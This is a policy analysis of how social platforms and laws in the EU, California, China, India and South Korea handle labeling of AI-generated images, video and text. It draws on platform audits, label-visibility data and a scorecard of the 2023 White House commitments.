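Declarations by uploaders are the simplest basis for a label. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to disclose realistic AI content, while X offers a label but doesn't require it. In August 2026, Instagram's rule covered video and audio but not images. In examples on a Meta help page, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market needs a label, but a picture of a person riding a bull does not. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected that month, uploaders had applied 42% of Instagram's AI labels and 37% of TikTok's.

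People who want to deceive won't declare AI content, and honest uploaders may hesitate too. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies reporting that engagement can fall when a post has an AI label. Instagram has responded by penalizing missing labels. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* describes how Instagram told accounts built around an AI-generated person to add a profile label or lose recommendations. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram announced the same penalty on 2 December 2026 for unlabeled AI images and videos that show realistic people or scenes. Creators can request a review, since Instagram admits that its systems may make mistakes. The penalty works only if Instagram can detect undeclared AI content, so Instagram still needs the other three kinds of evidence.

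Labeling based on metadata doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, but it works only if the metadata is still intact when the file reaches the platform. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that nine platforms, including Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, mentioned looking for signals attached during production.

A watermark could help identify AI content when the metadata is gone, but platforms disclose little about whether they look for other companies' watermarks. TikTok and YouTube name Content Credentials among their methods, Instagram refers to industry-standard signals, and X names no method. TikTok (2025) announced it was testing an invisible watermark. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find the ones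 they were built to read. A platform with access to those tools could therefore have recognized some of the files even after its own processing removed the metadata.

A classifier can catch AI-generated files that have no marks, but it can also mislabel genuine footage. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains how the company handled this risk when it introduced automatic detection in May 2026. If an uploader doesn't declare AI use and the system detects a significant amount of photorealistic AI content, YouTube adds a label, which the uploader can remove. Uploaders can't remove the label from a video made with YouTube's own AI tools, or from one whose Content Credentials show that it is fully AI-generated. The removal option protects people whose real footage is mislabeled, but someone who uploads an unmarked fake can also use it to remove a correct label.

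YouTube also differs from Instagram on incentives. It promises that a label alone won't affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, which gives honest uploaders less reason not to disclose their use of AI.

### What viewers see

Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the wording of labels on four platforms in August 2026. They also measured how many of the labels viewers could see without opening a post's description. The percentages for Instagram and YouTube cover only their short videos, Reels and Shorts.

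| Platform | Main wording | Position | Visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "AI info" or "Likely made with AI" | "AI info" on the post; "Likely made with AI" only in the description | 60% |
| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated" or "Contains AI-generated media" | On the video | 100% |
| X | "Made with AI" or "Made with Grok Imagine" | On the post | 100% |
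| YouTube | "AI" or "Made with AI" | On Shorts and below the player for longer videos; only in the description for unrealistic or slightly altered content | 82% |

TikTok's wording is the most informative because it distinguishes AI content that the uploader disclosed from AI content that TikTok identified itself. X's labels are easy to see, but viewers can't click them for an explanation. YouTube's label placement is much better now than before May 2026. Until then, most of its labels were in the expanded description.

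LinkedIn uses the small Content Credentials tag it announced in 2024. Pinterest announced in April 2025 that it would use the same standard to label AI-generated images, but it didn't promise to do the same for video, according to The Washington Post.

Few people click a label to learn more. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than 380 billion appearances of its "AI info" label on Facebook and more than 1 trillion on Instagram. Users clicked the label or otherwise interacted with it about 26 million times on Facebook and 60 million times on Instagram, or roughly once per 15,000 appearances. Many people may have learned all they wanted from the words "AI info", but very few will see details that a platform puts behind a click, such as whether AI made the whole picture or retouched part of it.

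### Real photographs "Made with AI"

Meta used a more definite label, "Made with AI", when it began labeling AI content in May 2024. The label soon appeared on photographs that people had taken with cameras. Photographer Peter Yan asked Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, why a picture of Mount Fuji had the label. Yan had used a generative AI tool to remove a trash bin from the picture, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). Former White House photographer Pete Souza complained that Instagram had practically forced him to use the label, according to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*.

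PetaPixel, a photography news site, reproduced the problem by removing a speck from a photograph. Instagram added its AI tag when the tester used Photoshop's Generative Fill, but not when the tester got the same result with the Spot Healing Brush or the Clone Stamp. Pasting the Generative Fill version into a new document before saving it also avoided the tag.

In *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), PetaPixel then tested more tools and traced the difference in labeling to metadata. Generative Fill attached C2PA information to the file. Generative Remove, a newer Adobe tool then in early release, used the same AI technology but attached none, and Instagram didn't tag its edits. Instagram also didn't tag pictures made entirely with the online version of Stable Diffusion, or a screenshot of a picture from Meta's own generator, even though Meta's visible AI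 sticker was still on it.

Instagram labeled pictures based on their metadata, regardless of how much AI had changed them. As a result, it tagged cleaned-up photographs and missed some wholly synthetic pictures.

Adobe's Andy Parsons told PetaPixel that platforms should describe an image as made with AI only when it is wholly AI-generated. For edited photographs, he wanted viewers to be able to see the full editing history. Meta could have used that history to keep a strong label for synthetic pictures and add a milder one for retouched photographs.

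Meta chose one vague label for both content made with AI and content edited with it. On 1 July 2024 it changed the wording from "Made with AI" to "AI info" and acknowledged that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta later submitted the episode as a case study to the Partnership on AI, which has published a framework for handling synthetic media. According to the Partnership's summary, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the new label covers both kinds of content.

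The change was fairer to photographers because the label no longer implied that AI had made their pictures, but it also gave viewers less information about actual fakes. PetaPixel pointed out that the system would still burden Photoshop users more than people using generators that add no marks. AI Forensics, in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found that Meta's labels were often invisible until users expanded the post's description. At that time, Instagram didn't show the labels on its website at all, but it did by August 2026.

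### What happened to test files

Several groups have tested platforms by uploading AI content and looking for labels. In an October 2025 test by The Washington Post, only YouTube disclosed that a Sora video was synthetic. The test used a single file, so it can't show how often platforms fail to disclose AI content.

Only some of the eight platforms had promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had, so they fell short of their own commitments when they showed no label. Meta's and Pinterest's promises covered only images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection to the C2PA standard. OpenAI said it also put an invisible marker in Sora videos, but it kept the detector internal, so the platforms couldn't use the marker as a backup.

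In a larger test that October, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labeled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos made with its own AI tool but none made with other companies' tools. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, even though doing so doesn't require cooperation with other companies.

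For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. Whether a file was labeled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

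LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed different companies' marks. Both labeled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, so both would have scored 100% if Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn would have scored zero if Indicator had used only Meta's tools. A platform's score therefore depends heavily on which generators the testers choose.

Rijsbosch and colleagues used a wider range of generators but fewer files. On 21 September 2026, they posted their 17 pictures and videos from an empty account with standard settings, then checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. They could post only the eight videos to YouTube. The four platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

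| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The difference for Instagram is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from the different generators and the addition of video, but Instagram probably also got better at reading marks. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Even if YouTube's eight videos had been a random sample of AI video, a result of five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 86%.

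Unlike most of the other platforms, TikTok also wrote its AI labels into the files that users could download, both in ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. If someone later posts a downloaded video elsewhere, the next platform can read the label from the file.

All these tests used fresh files from commercial tools. The testers did not crop the pictures, pass them through a messaging app or make them with an open-source model that adds no marks. The results are therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of how platforms handle the AI content people normally post.

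### Labels on posts already in circulation

To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. Using new accounts, they searched for 15 words connected with risks to society, such as "war", "police" and "trump", and five connected with AI. At least two researchers then judged each post in a random sample of 500.

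The team based its definition of a deepfake on EU guidance. The content had to be generated or manipulated, realistically depict something that exists or could exist, and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The team judged this from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience who watches a post once at normal speed.

Of the 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also found fabricated war footage and many AI depictions of politicians.

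With 43 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20% to 47%. The result applies to posts found through these searches, not to each platform as a whole. The researchers counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged unclear or genuine had an AI label, and the platform or the uploader may have had information about them that trained observers couldn't get by looking.

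The 33% labeling rate is about half the rate for the team's own uploads. The two samples differ in many ways, but lost marks are a likely cause of the gap, since a fake may have passed through several apps before it reached the platform. Labels were more common on posts found through AI-related words, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are more willing to disclose that they used AI.

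### Billions of labels, but no rate

Platforms' published totals look far more impressive than these test results. TikTok reported more than 1.3 billion labeled videos in November 2025. According to ChannelX (2026), the total had passed 3 billion by July 2026, an increase of roughly 7 million a day.

Like Meta's totals for 2024, these figures don't show how much AI content went unlabeled. If TikTok had labeled 90% of its AI videos, 3 billion labels would leave about 330 million videos unlabeled. If it had labeled only a third, as in Indicator's March test, 6 billion would be unlabeled. The number of labels also rises when people post more AI videos, even if detection doesn't improve.

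In a risk assessment for the EU, TikTok emphasized that it had labeled more than 4 million AI videos within a year. But in 2025, AI Forensics found that 58% and 41% of the AI content in its two TikTok samples had no label.

A platform could estimate its own labeling rate by having people examine a random sample of posts, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. It could do this better than outsiders because it can see upload records and metadata that the public can't. The EU runs a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but users can't filter it for labeling decisions by the four platforms the team studied.

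Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute Indicator's October 2025 findings and described labeling as a work in progress that would improve. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon told The Washington Post that "adoption will take time and this work is ongoing". Most platforms did improve in later tests, which partly supports the companies' statements. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI told Indicator that companies facing real technical obstacles should identify them so that others could help, and not use complexity as "a shield for inaction". Her request is reasonable, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company's labeling falls short because the problem is difficult or because the company gives it low priority.

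### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Political advertisers can disclose AI in the ad itself, without waiting for a platform to detect it. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads for the US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of these videos did not disclose the use of AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

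The true share without disclosure could be higher. According to an earlier Wesleyan Media Project release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and watched for deepfakes. Searching for disclaimers favors ads that disclose, while an undisclosed AI background in an otherwise ordinary ad is easy to miss. Following news reports may instead overstate the share without disclosure, since an ad that conceals its use of AI is more likely to cause controversy.

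These figures describe advertisers' disclosures, so they don't test platform labels. Some of the ads ran on television, where social media labels don't appear. Online, labeling varied during the Texas primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice on a video from a parody channel that often uses AI to portray public figures as children. An AI video that Senator John Cornyn posted, depicting Representative Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", had no disclosure.

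In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) link the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. The Munich accord had lapsed by then and had never applied to the campaigns that bought the ads.

### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Arosha Bandara of the Open University in Britain and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labeling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, The Washington Post reported. Other studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed found that labels can help counter misinformation. In one of them, users generally valued the labels and wanted platforms to apply them to all AI content.

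A video may still influence people who know it is fake, though. In one study in the review, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) reported that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite transparency warnings. If this holds on social media, a label may be enough for an obvious novelty clip but too weak for a fabricated confession or war crime. Platforms would still have to consider removing such videos or limiting their reach.

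Some labels make people doubt things that are true. The review includes evidence that viewers became less likely to believe accurate claims when AI-generated content accompanied them. For example, a viewer who sees "AI info" on an illustration beside a correct news report may take it as a warning about the report. Researchers have therefore compared labels that describe how the content was made with labels that warn of possible harm. A platform can apply the first kind from metadata alone, but the second requires judging whether the content is misleading, which is much harder to automate.

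Partial labeling carries a further risk, because people may take a missing label as a sign that something is real. Studies in the review found that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that has none. A short calculation shows how misleading the absence of a label can be. If a is the share of posts that are AI-generated, r is the share of those that the platform labels, and no real posts get labels by mistake, the share of unlabeled posts that are AI-generated is

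a(1 − r) / (1 − ar)

In June 2025, AI Forensics found AI content in roughly a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. If 25% of posts were AI-generated and a third of those were labeled, about 18% of unlabeled posts would still be AI-generated. If the platform labeled 90% of AI posts, that share would fall to about 3%. Viewers would then have better reason to trust unlabeled posts, which could make the remaining fakes more persuasive.

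## The laws that turned promises into duties

The White House signatories intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Such rules on labeling took effect in China in September 2025, in South Korea and India in early 2026, and in the EU and California on 2 August 2026. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for failing to mark AI content, but its AI Act places almost no duties on the platforms where most people see that content.

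### What Article 50 requires

The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out the amended law, which gives providers and deployers separate duties. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and must make it possible to detect that AI made or changed the content. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Deployers must disclose that deepfakes are artificial, and must also disclose when text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated.

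This goes further than the 2023 pledge, which covered neither text nor the people who use generators. It also makes detection part of the duty. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the marks has not complied. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

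Article 50 also requires that people get this information clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the content. For a deepfake, that means a label people can see or hear without special tools. For a machine-readable mark, the Commission takes "first exposure" to be the moment someone opens a detector to check a file. A provider can therefore meet its duty even if most viewers never learn that AI was involved. This reading is generous, but a stricter one would come close to requiring a visible label on everything an AI system produces, and the article requires such labels only for deepfakes and some texts.

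### Edits, hobbyists and other exceptions

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that leave the substance of the original intact. The guidelines give grammar correction, red-eye removal, the coloring of black-and-white pictures and translation as examples. Anthropic's text watermark covers translations, so it goes further than the Commission thinks necessary. Providers don't have to mark source code either, but they must mark summaries, as well as pictures whose meaning AI has changed by adding or removing people or objects.

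A deepfake label depends on a different test, which is whether the content resembles something that exists or plausibly could and falsely appears authentic or truthful, whatever the deployer intended. A realistic video of a politician giving an invented speech qualifies, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Removing a passerby from the background of a photo usually changes too little to make it a deepfake. By that standard, the photograph of Mount Fuji that Instagram labeled in 2024 because a trash bin had been edited out would probably not need a deepfake label.

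Artists, satirists and filmmakers must still disclose deepfakes, but they can do so without spoiling the work, for example in the opening credits. Publishers such as newspapers can print AI-written text without a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. They must still label deepfakes, even after editorial review.

The largest gap is that Article 50's labeling duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The guidelines extend this exemption to deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. An influencer who regularly earns money from posts counts as a professional and must label a deepfake, but a hobbyist who posts the same one doesn't have to, and viewers usually can't tell which of the two posted it. The provider of the AI system must still mark the file in either case, and other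 laws may apply to the hobbyist's post.

Open-source software creates another gap. An AI system released under an open license has to comply like any other, but a developer that releases only a model, which others must build into a working system, has no duty under Article 50. If someone runs such a model at home for personal use, there may be no provider or deployer who has to mark or label the result. The law also doesn't require anyone to add marks or deepfake labels to content generated before 2 August 2026.

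### How the marking deadline moved

The AI Act gave companies two years to prepare for Article 50. On 19 November 2025, with less than nine months left, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The package included a six-month delay to the marking duty, to 2 February 2027 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*).

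Parliament wanted a delay of only three months. It adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies pressed for twelve months, arguing that even six was too short while the code explaining how to comply was unfinished. William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that talks failed in late April over a separate dispute about AI in regulated products such as machinery. On 7 May, after a nine-hour session, negotiators agreed to a four-month delay, to 2 December 2026.

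Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

According to the Commission's guidelines, the extension to 2 December covers only marking and detection, and only for systems that were on the market before 2 August. A company that launched a new generator on 3 August had to mark its output immediately, and deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes. In May, the law firm William Fry had described 2 December more broadly, as the date for providers of generative AI in general.

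The companies had some grounds for complaint. The final code appeared 53 days before Article 50 began to apply, and the guidelines are dated only 13 days before. Providers of older systems had 175 days from the code's appearance. But much of the technology, including the C2PA standard and Google's watermark, was already years old.

### What the EU labeling code adds

Article 50 lists qualities that marks must have but doesn't name a technique. The EU labeling code specifies which techniques to use. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, concluded that no single technique yet has all four qualities for most content, especially content that can spread online. Signatories must therefore use two techniques. They attach signed metadata to images, audio, video and text files such as PDFs, and they put an invisible watermark in the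 content itself.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages shorter than 200 tokens need no watermark. A company may later switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as watermarks and metadata combined.

Signatories must also make their best efforts to preserve marks added elsewhere. If a user uploads a photograph with Content Credentials to a signatory's AI editor, the editor should keep the credentials where technically feasible. The signatory's terms must forbid users from intentionally removing metadata marks, and the signatory can't market tools designed to defeat the marks.

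Each signatory must provide a free detector for its own marks, and the detector must be open to the public if the public may see the content. But because short or edited passages of text can give misleading results, companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts, as Anthropic has done. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must get free access with no limit on volume. Google's public SynthID site caps daily checks and forbids bulk ones, so Google would need to give these groups access some other way.

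The code uses the word "will" for mandatory measures and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. The difference matters in several places:

| Subject | Mandatory for signatories | Encouraged or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark; only a watermark for plain text | Fingerprints or logs of generated content |
| Information in the metadata | Whether AI generated or manipulated the content | Names of the company and AI system, time of creation, type of edit |
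| Marks already on a file | Best efforts to keep metadata when the signatory's AI system processes the file | Keeping metadata on the signatory's own platform or search engine |
| Detection | A free detector for the signatory's marks | A tool that recognizes the signatory's AI content after the marks are gone |
| Deepfake labels | The letters "AI", visible without a click | The word "generated" or "modified" |

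In one respect, the mandatory part is weaker than the White House pledge. The 2023 signatories agreed that a mark should identify the service or model that made the content, whereas the code only encourages companies to include those names. A mark that shows AI involvement but not its source is enough for a label, but is much less useful to an investigator.

The code also sets no minimum success rate. Signatories must test whether their marks survive screenshots, cropping, compression, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies use their own tests and report the results, which regulators can review. This is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had to test anything, but two companies could both report good results from tests of very different difficulty.

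Making the wording on deepfake labels optional fits poorly with the evidence behind it. The Commission's AI Office tested versions of an EU icon with people in several member states. Versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer than those without. Yet signatories only have to show the letters "AI". As with Meta's "AI info", viewers can't tell from those letters whether AI invented a scene or retouched it.

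### One check for many companies' marks

Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, which happens to be the date the Commission first proposed for marking itself. They can choose among several approaches:

- A common access method lets one tool send a query to many companies' detectors and interpret the answers.
- A publicly readable signpost in the content tells software which company's detector to use.
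- A group of signatories runs a shared detector that any other signatory can join.

Companies may also use another method that achieves a comparable result. The signpost is the most efficient, since software can read it and contact a single detector. But it adds another signal to the content, which must not weaken the main watermark and could be damaged by editing. A common access method requires no change to the mark, but a tool might have to query dozens of companies about every file. Under the code, companies that choose this method should read a signpost first if one is available.

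Google's SynthID site already covers four companies, but only because they all use Google's technology. The code requires cooperation between companies that use different watermarks, which is harder and more useful.

### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary and emphasizes that it adds no obligations to those in the AI Act. Companies that sign it benefit mainly in how regulators treat them. Regulators will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the code's measures, and may reduce a fine if it has.

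The European Commission explains that companies that don't sign the code have to show that their own methods are adequate, and that different national authorities will assess this individually. The guidelines advise these companies to compare their methods with the code measure by measure and to expect more requests for information. That gives a large company with users in every member state a strong reason to sign.

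However, the code states that adherence to it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with Article 50, and a signatory that ships unmarked output still breaches that article.

### Who signed and who is missing

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed Section 1, for providers, and 219 had signed Section 2, for deployers, so 56 organizations had signed both.

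Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed Section 1 but not Section 2. Cohere, Synthesia and the German company Aleph Alpha also signed as providers. Black Forest Labs, which never joined the White House commitments, signed both sections.

Several large companies are on neither list, including the generative AI providers Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI, Suno and xAI. Only six of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments have signed. The owners of six of the 13 popular AI services in the August 2026 detector census have signed.

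Companies can stay off the list without breaking the law. Article 50 applies to them either way, and they may comply by other means. Adobe already uses Content Credentials, for instance, and Apple has chosen SynthID. Some companies on the list have small products that few people will ever see. The list shows which companies have accepted a common method and closer checks on whether they follow it, but it is a poor measure of how much AI content is marked.

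Section 2 drew different signatories, including Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, several news sites and many advertising agencies. TikTok, X, Snapchat and Pinterest are on neither list, and Google and Meta, which own YouTube and Instagram, signed only as providers. Section 2 binds organizations that make deepfakes or publish AI text, which makes the platforms' absence less surprising. Even if every large platform had signed it, none would have had a duty to label what its users upload.

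### Why the EU leaves platforms mostly free

The Commission's guidelines state that a platform that only distributes other people's AI content is not a deployer, so it is not liable under the AI Act if it strips or ignores a mark. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, and the code has similar language for signatories that run platforms, but neither creates a duty.

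A platform has duties under Article 50 when it offers its own generator. Meta, for instance, must mark images from Meta AI, no matter where users post them. But if someone uploads a marked picture from another company's generator to Instagram, Article 50 doesn't oblige Meta to read the mark or show a label.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the gap. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. The measures it lists include prominent labels on realistic fakes, which can apply to fakes made without AI. But a platform could argue that other measures reduce the risk enough. The Commission would then have to dispute the platform's whole approach to that risk, which is much harder than showing that one video lacked a label.

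The division of duties is defensible because the company that makes a generator can mark every file and the person who publishes a deepfake knows where it came from, while a platform has to infer a file's origin from whatever evidence survives. But a platform doesn't have to infer anything when a file arrives with a valid mark, so lawmakers could have required platforms to act on readable marks without making them responsible for every fake they fail to detect.

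Professional uploaders may still depend on platforms for labeling. The guidelines let them use a platform's labeling tool if it produces a clear and distinguishable disclosure, which can avoid putting two labels on one video. A label that appears only after a viewer opens the description would not meet the code's standard. An advertiser who relied on a tool that produced this kind of label could be in breach while the platform that designed it was not.

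### California brings platforms in from 2027

California's AI Transparency Act became law in 2024, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The act applies to companies whose generators have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and provide a free public detector. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label.

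California's law requires the hidden disclosure to include more than the EU code does. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, which is close to what the White House signatories promised. The law doesn't cover text, so a company can leave its chatbot's writing unmarked in California while marking it in the EU.

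The 2025 amendment also extended the law to platforms. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check content for origin data that follows widely adopted technical standards. If the data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, the service must tell users and let them inspect the details. It may not knowingly strip this data if keeping it is technically feasible.

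All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed a video's Content Credentials. A large platform that did this in 2027 would probably be breaking Californian law. The law doesn't help when a file lost its metadata before upload, and it may not cover a file whose only surviving mark is a company's own watermark, such as SynthID, because that watermark, unlike Content Credentials, doesn't follow an open standard.

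From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California will have to let users record a file's origin, with the feature switched on by default. This record will help people prove a recording came from a real device. Like Apple's Reference Image, it won't identify AI content, and most older devices will still produce files without it.

### China's graded labels, and rules in India and South Korea

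China's labeling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms the most detailed instructions. Providers must add visible or audible labels to many kinds of synthetic content and put hidden labels in the files' metadata. A platform then has to check what users post and choose a notice according to the evidence:

- If the metadata contain an AI label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
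- If the metadata contain no such label but the uploader declares the use of AI, it tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated.
- If it has neither but detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

This distinguishes a classifier's guess from a signed record. It also covers files that have lost their metadata, which California's rule does not. But the platform must act on weaker evidence, and marking genuine footage as suspected AI content could discredit a witness. The danger is greater in a country where the government already controls what platforms may show. The measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label if a user asks, but the provider must keep records of the request for at least six months.

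India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require large social media services to ask uploaders whether realistic audio or visual content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic content. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to disclose that its output is artificial. The act does not make a platform responsible for content just because someone else uploaded it.

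The five sets of rules give different answers when a marked file reaches a platform that didn't make it:

| Place | Must the platform show viewers that AI made the file? | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Not under Article 50 | Very large platforms may have to act under the Digital Services Act |
| California | Yes, from January 2027 | Applies only if standard origin data are still in the file |
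| China | Yes | Wording depends on the strength of the evidence |
| India | Yes, for large social media services | Relies first on the uploader's declaration |
| South Korea | No | Duties fall on companies that offer AI products and services |

A platform that already reads marks for users in China, India or California could do the same in Europe at little extra cost, but it has no obligation to. Companies can limit a feature to the places that require it, as OpenAI did when it turned on text watermarks automatically only for EU users.

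### Fines and the first months of enforcement

The maximum fine under Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower, so one with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is a minor expense for the largest AI companies.

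The Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of Article 50. The AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems and most deployers. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The law firm William Fry noted in May that some member states were behind schedule in designating their authorities.

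By 5 December 2026, regulators had been able to enforce the marking duty against older systems for only three days. They had had four months to act against new systems and unlabeled deepfakes, which is little time to investigate a company and hear its defense. The Commission's page on the code's signatories, updated on 18 November, mentions no investigation or fine, although a national authority would probably announce a case elsewhere.

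China has had longer to act, and in February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had acted against thousands of accounts over unlabeled AI content. Those cases concerned people who posted content, so they give little indication of how a regulator would treat a generator whose marks fail or a platform that ignores them. South Korea's government, by contrast, promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

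## How far the pledges were kept, and why

For most of the three years after the White House pledge, companies in the US and EU had no legal duty to label AI content. Two research teams measured what companies did early in that period. One gave companies an average score of 92% for marking, based on what they had published. The other tested image generators and found marks in 38% of them. Both results can be right because the teams looked at different companies and accepted different kinds of evidence.

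### The White House scorecard

Wang and colleagues took their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the White House commitments, with two to seven for each commitment. A company earned a point if its public documents showed, by 31 December 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside tests, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

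The researchers also gave a company credit for a constructive step even when it did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. A score of zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without publishing it.

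| Company | Overall score | Score for marking | Basis of the marking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | Its own products |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | Default |
| Google | 77% | 100% | Its own products |
| Microsoft | 73% | 100% | Its own products |
| Amazon | 67% | 100% | Its own products for images, default for audio |
| Meta | 67% | 100% | Its own products and research |
| IBM | 53% | 100% | Default |
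| Nvidia | 50% | 100% | Default |
| Salesforce | 50% | 100% | Default |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% | 100% | Default |
| Cohere | 43% | 100% | Default |
| Scale AI | 37% or 40% | 100% | Default |
| Adobe | 37% | 100% | Its own products |
| Inflection | 37% | 100% | Default |
| Stability AI | 37% | 75% | Its own products |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | No evidence of marking |

Companies scored 52% overall on average, according to the abstract of a paper that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Apple signed last, only five months before the cutoff. The paper gives two different totals each for Palantir and Scale AI.

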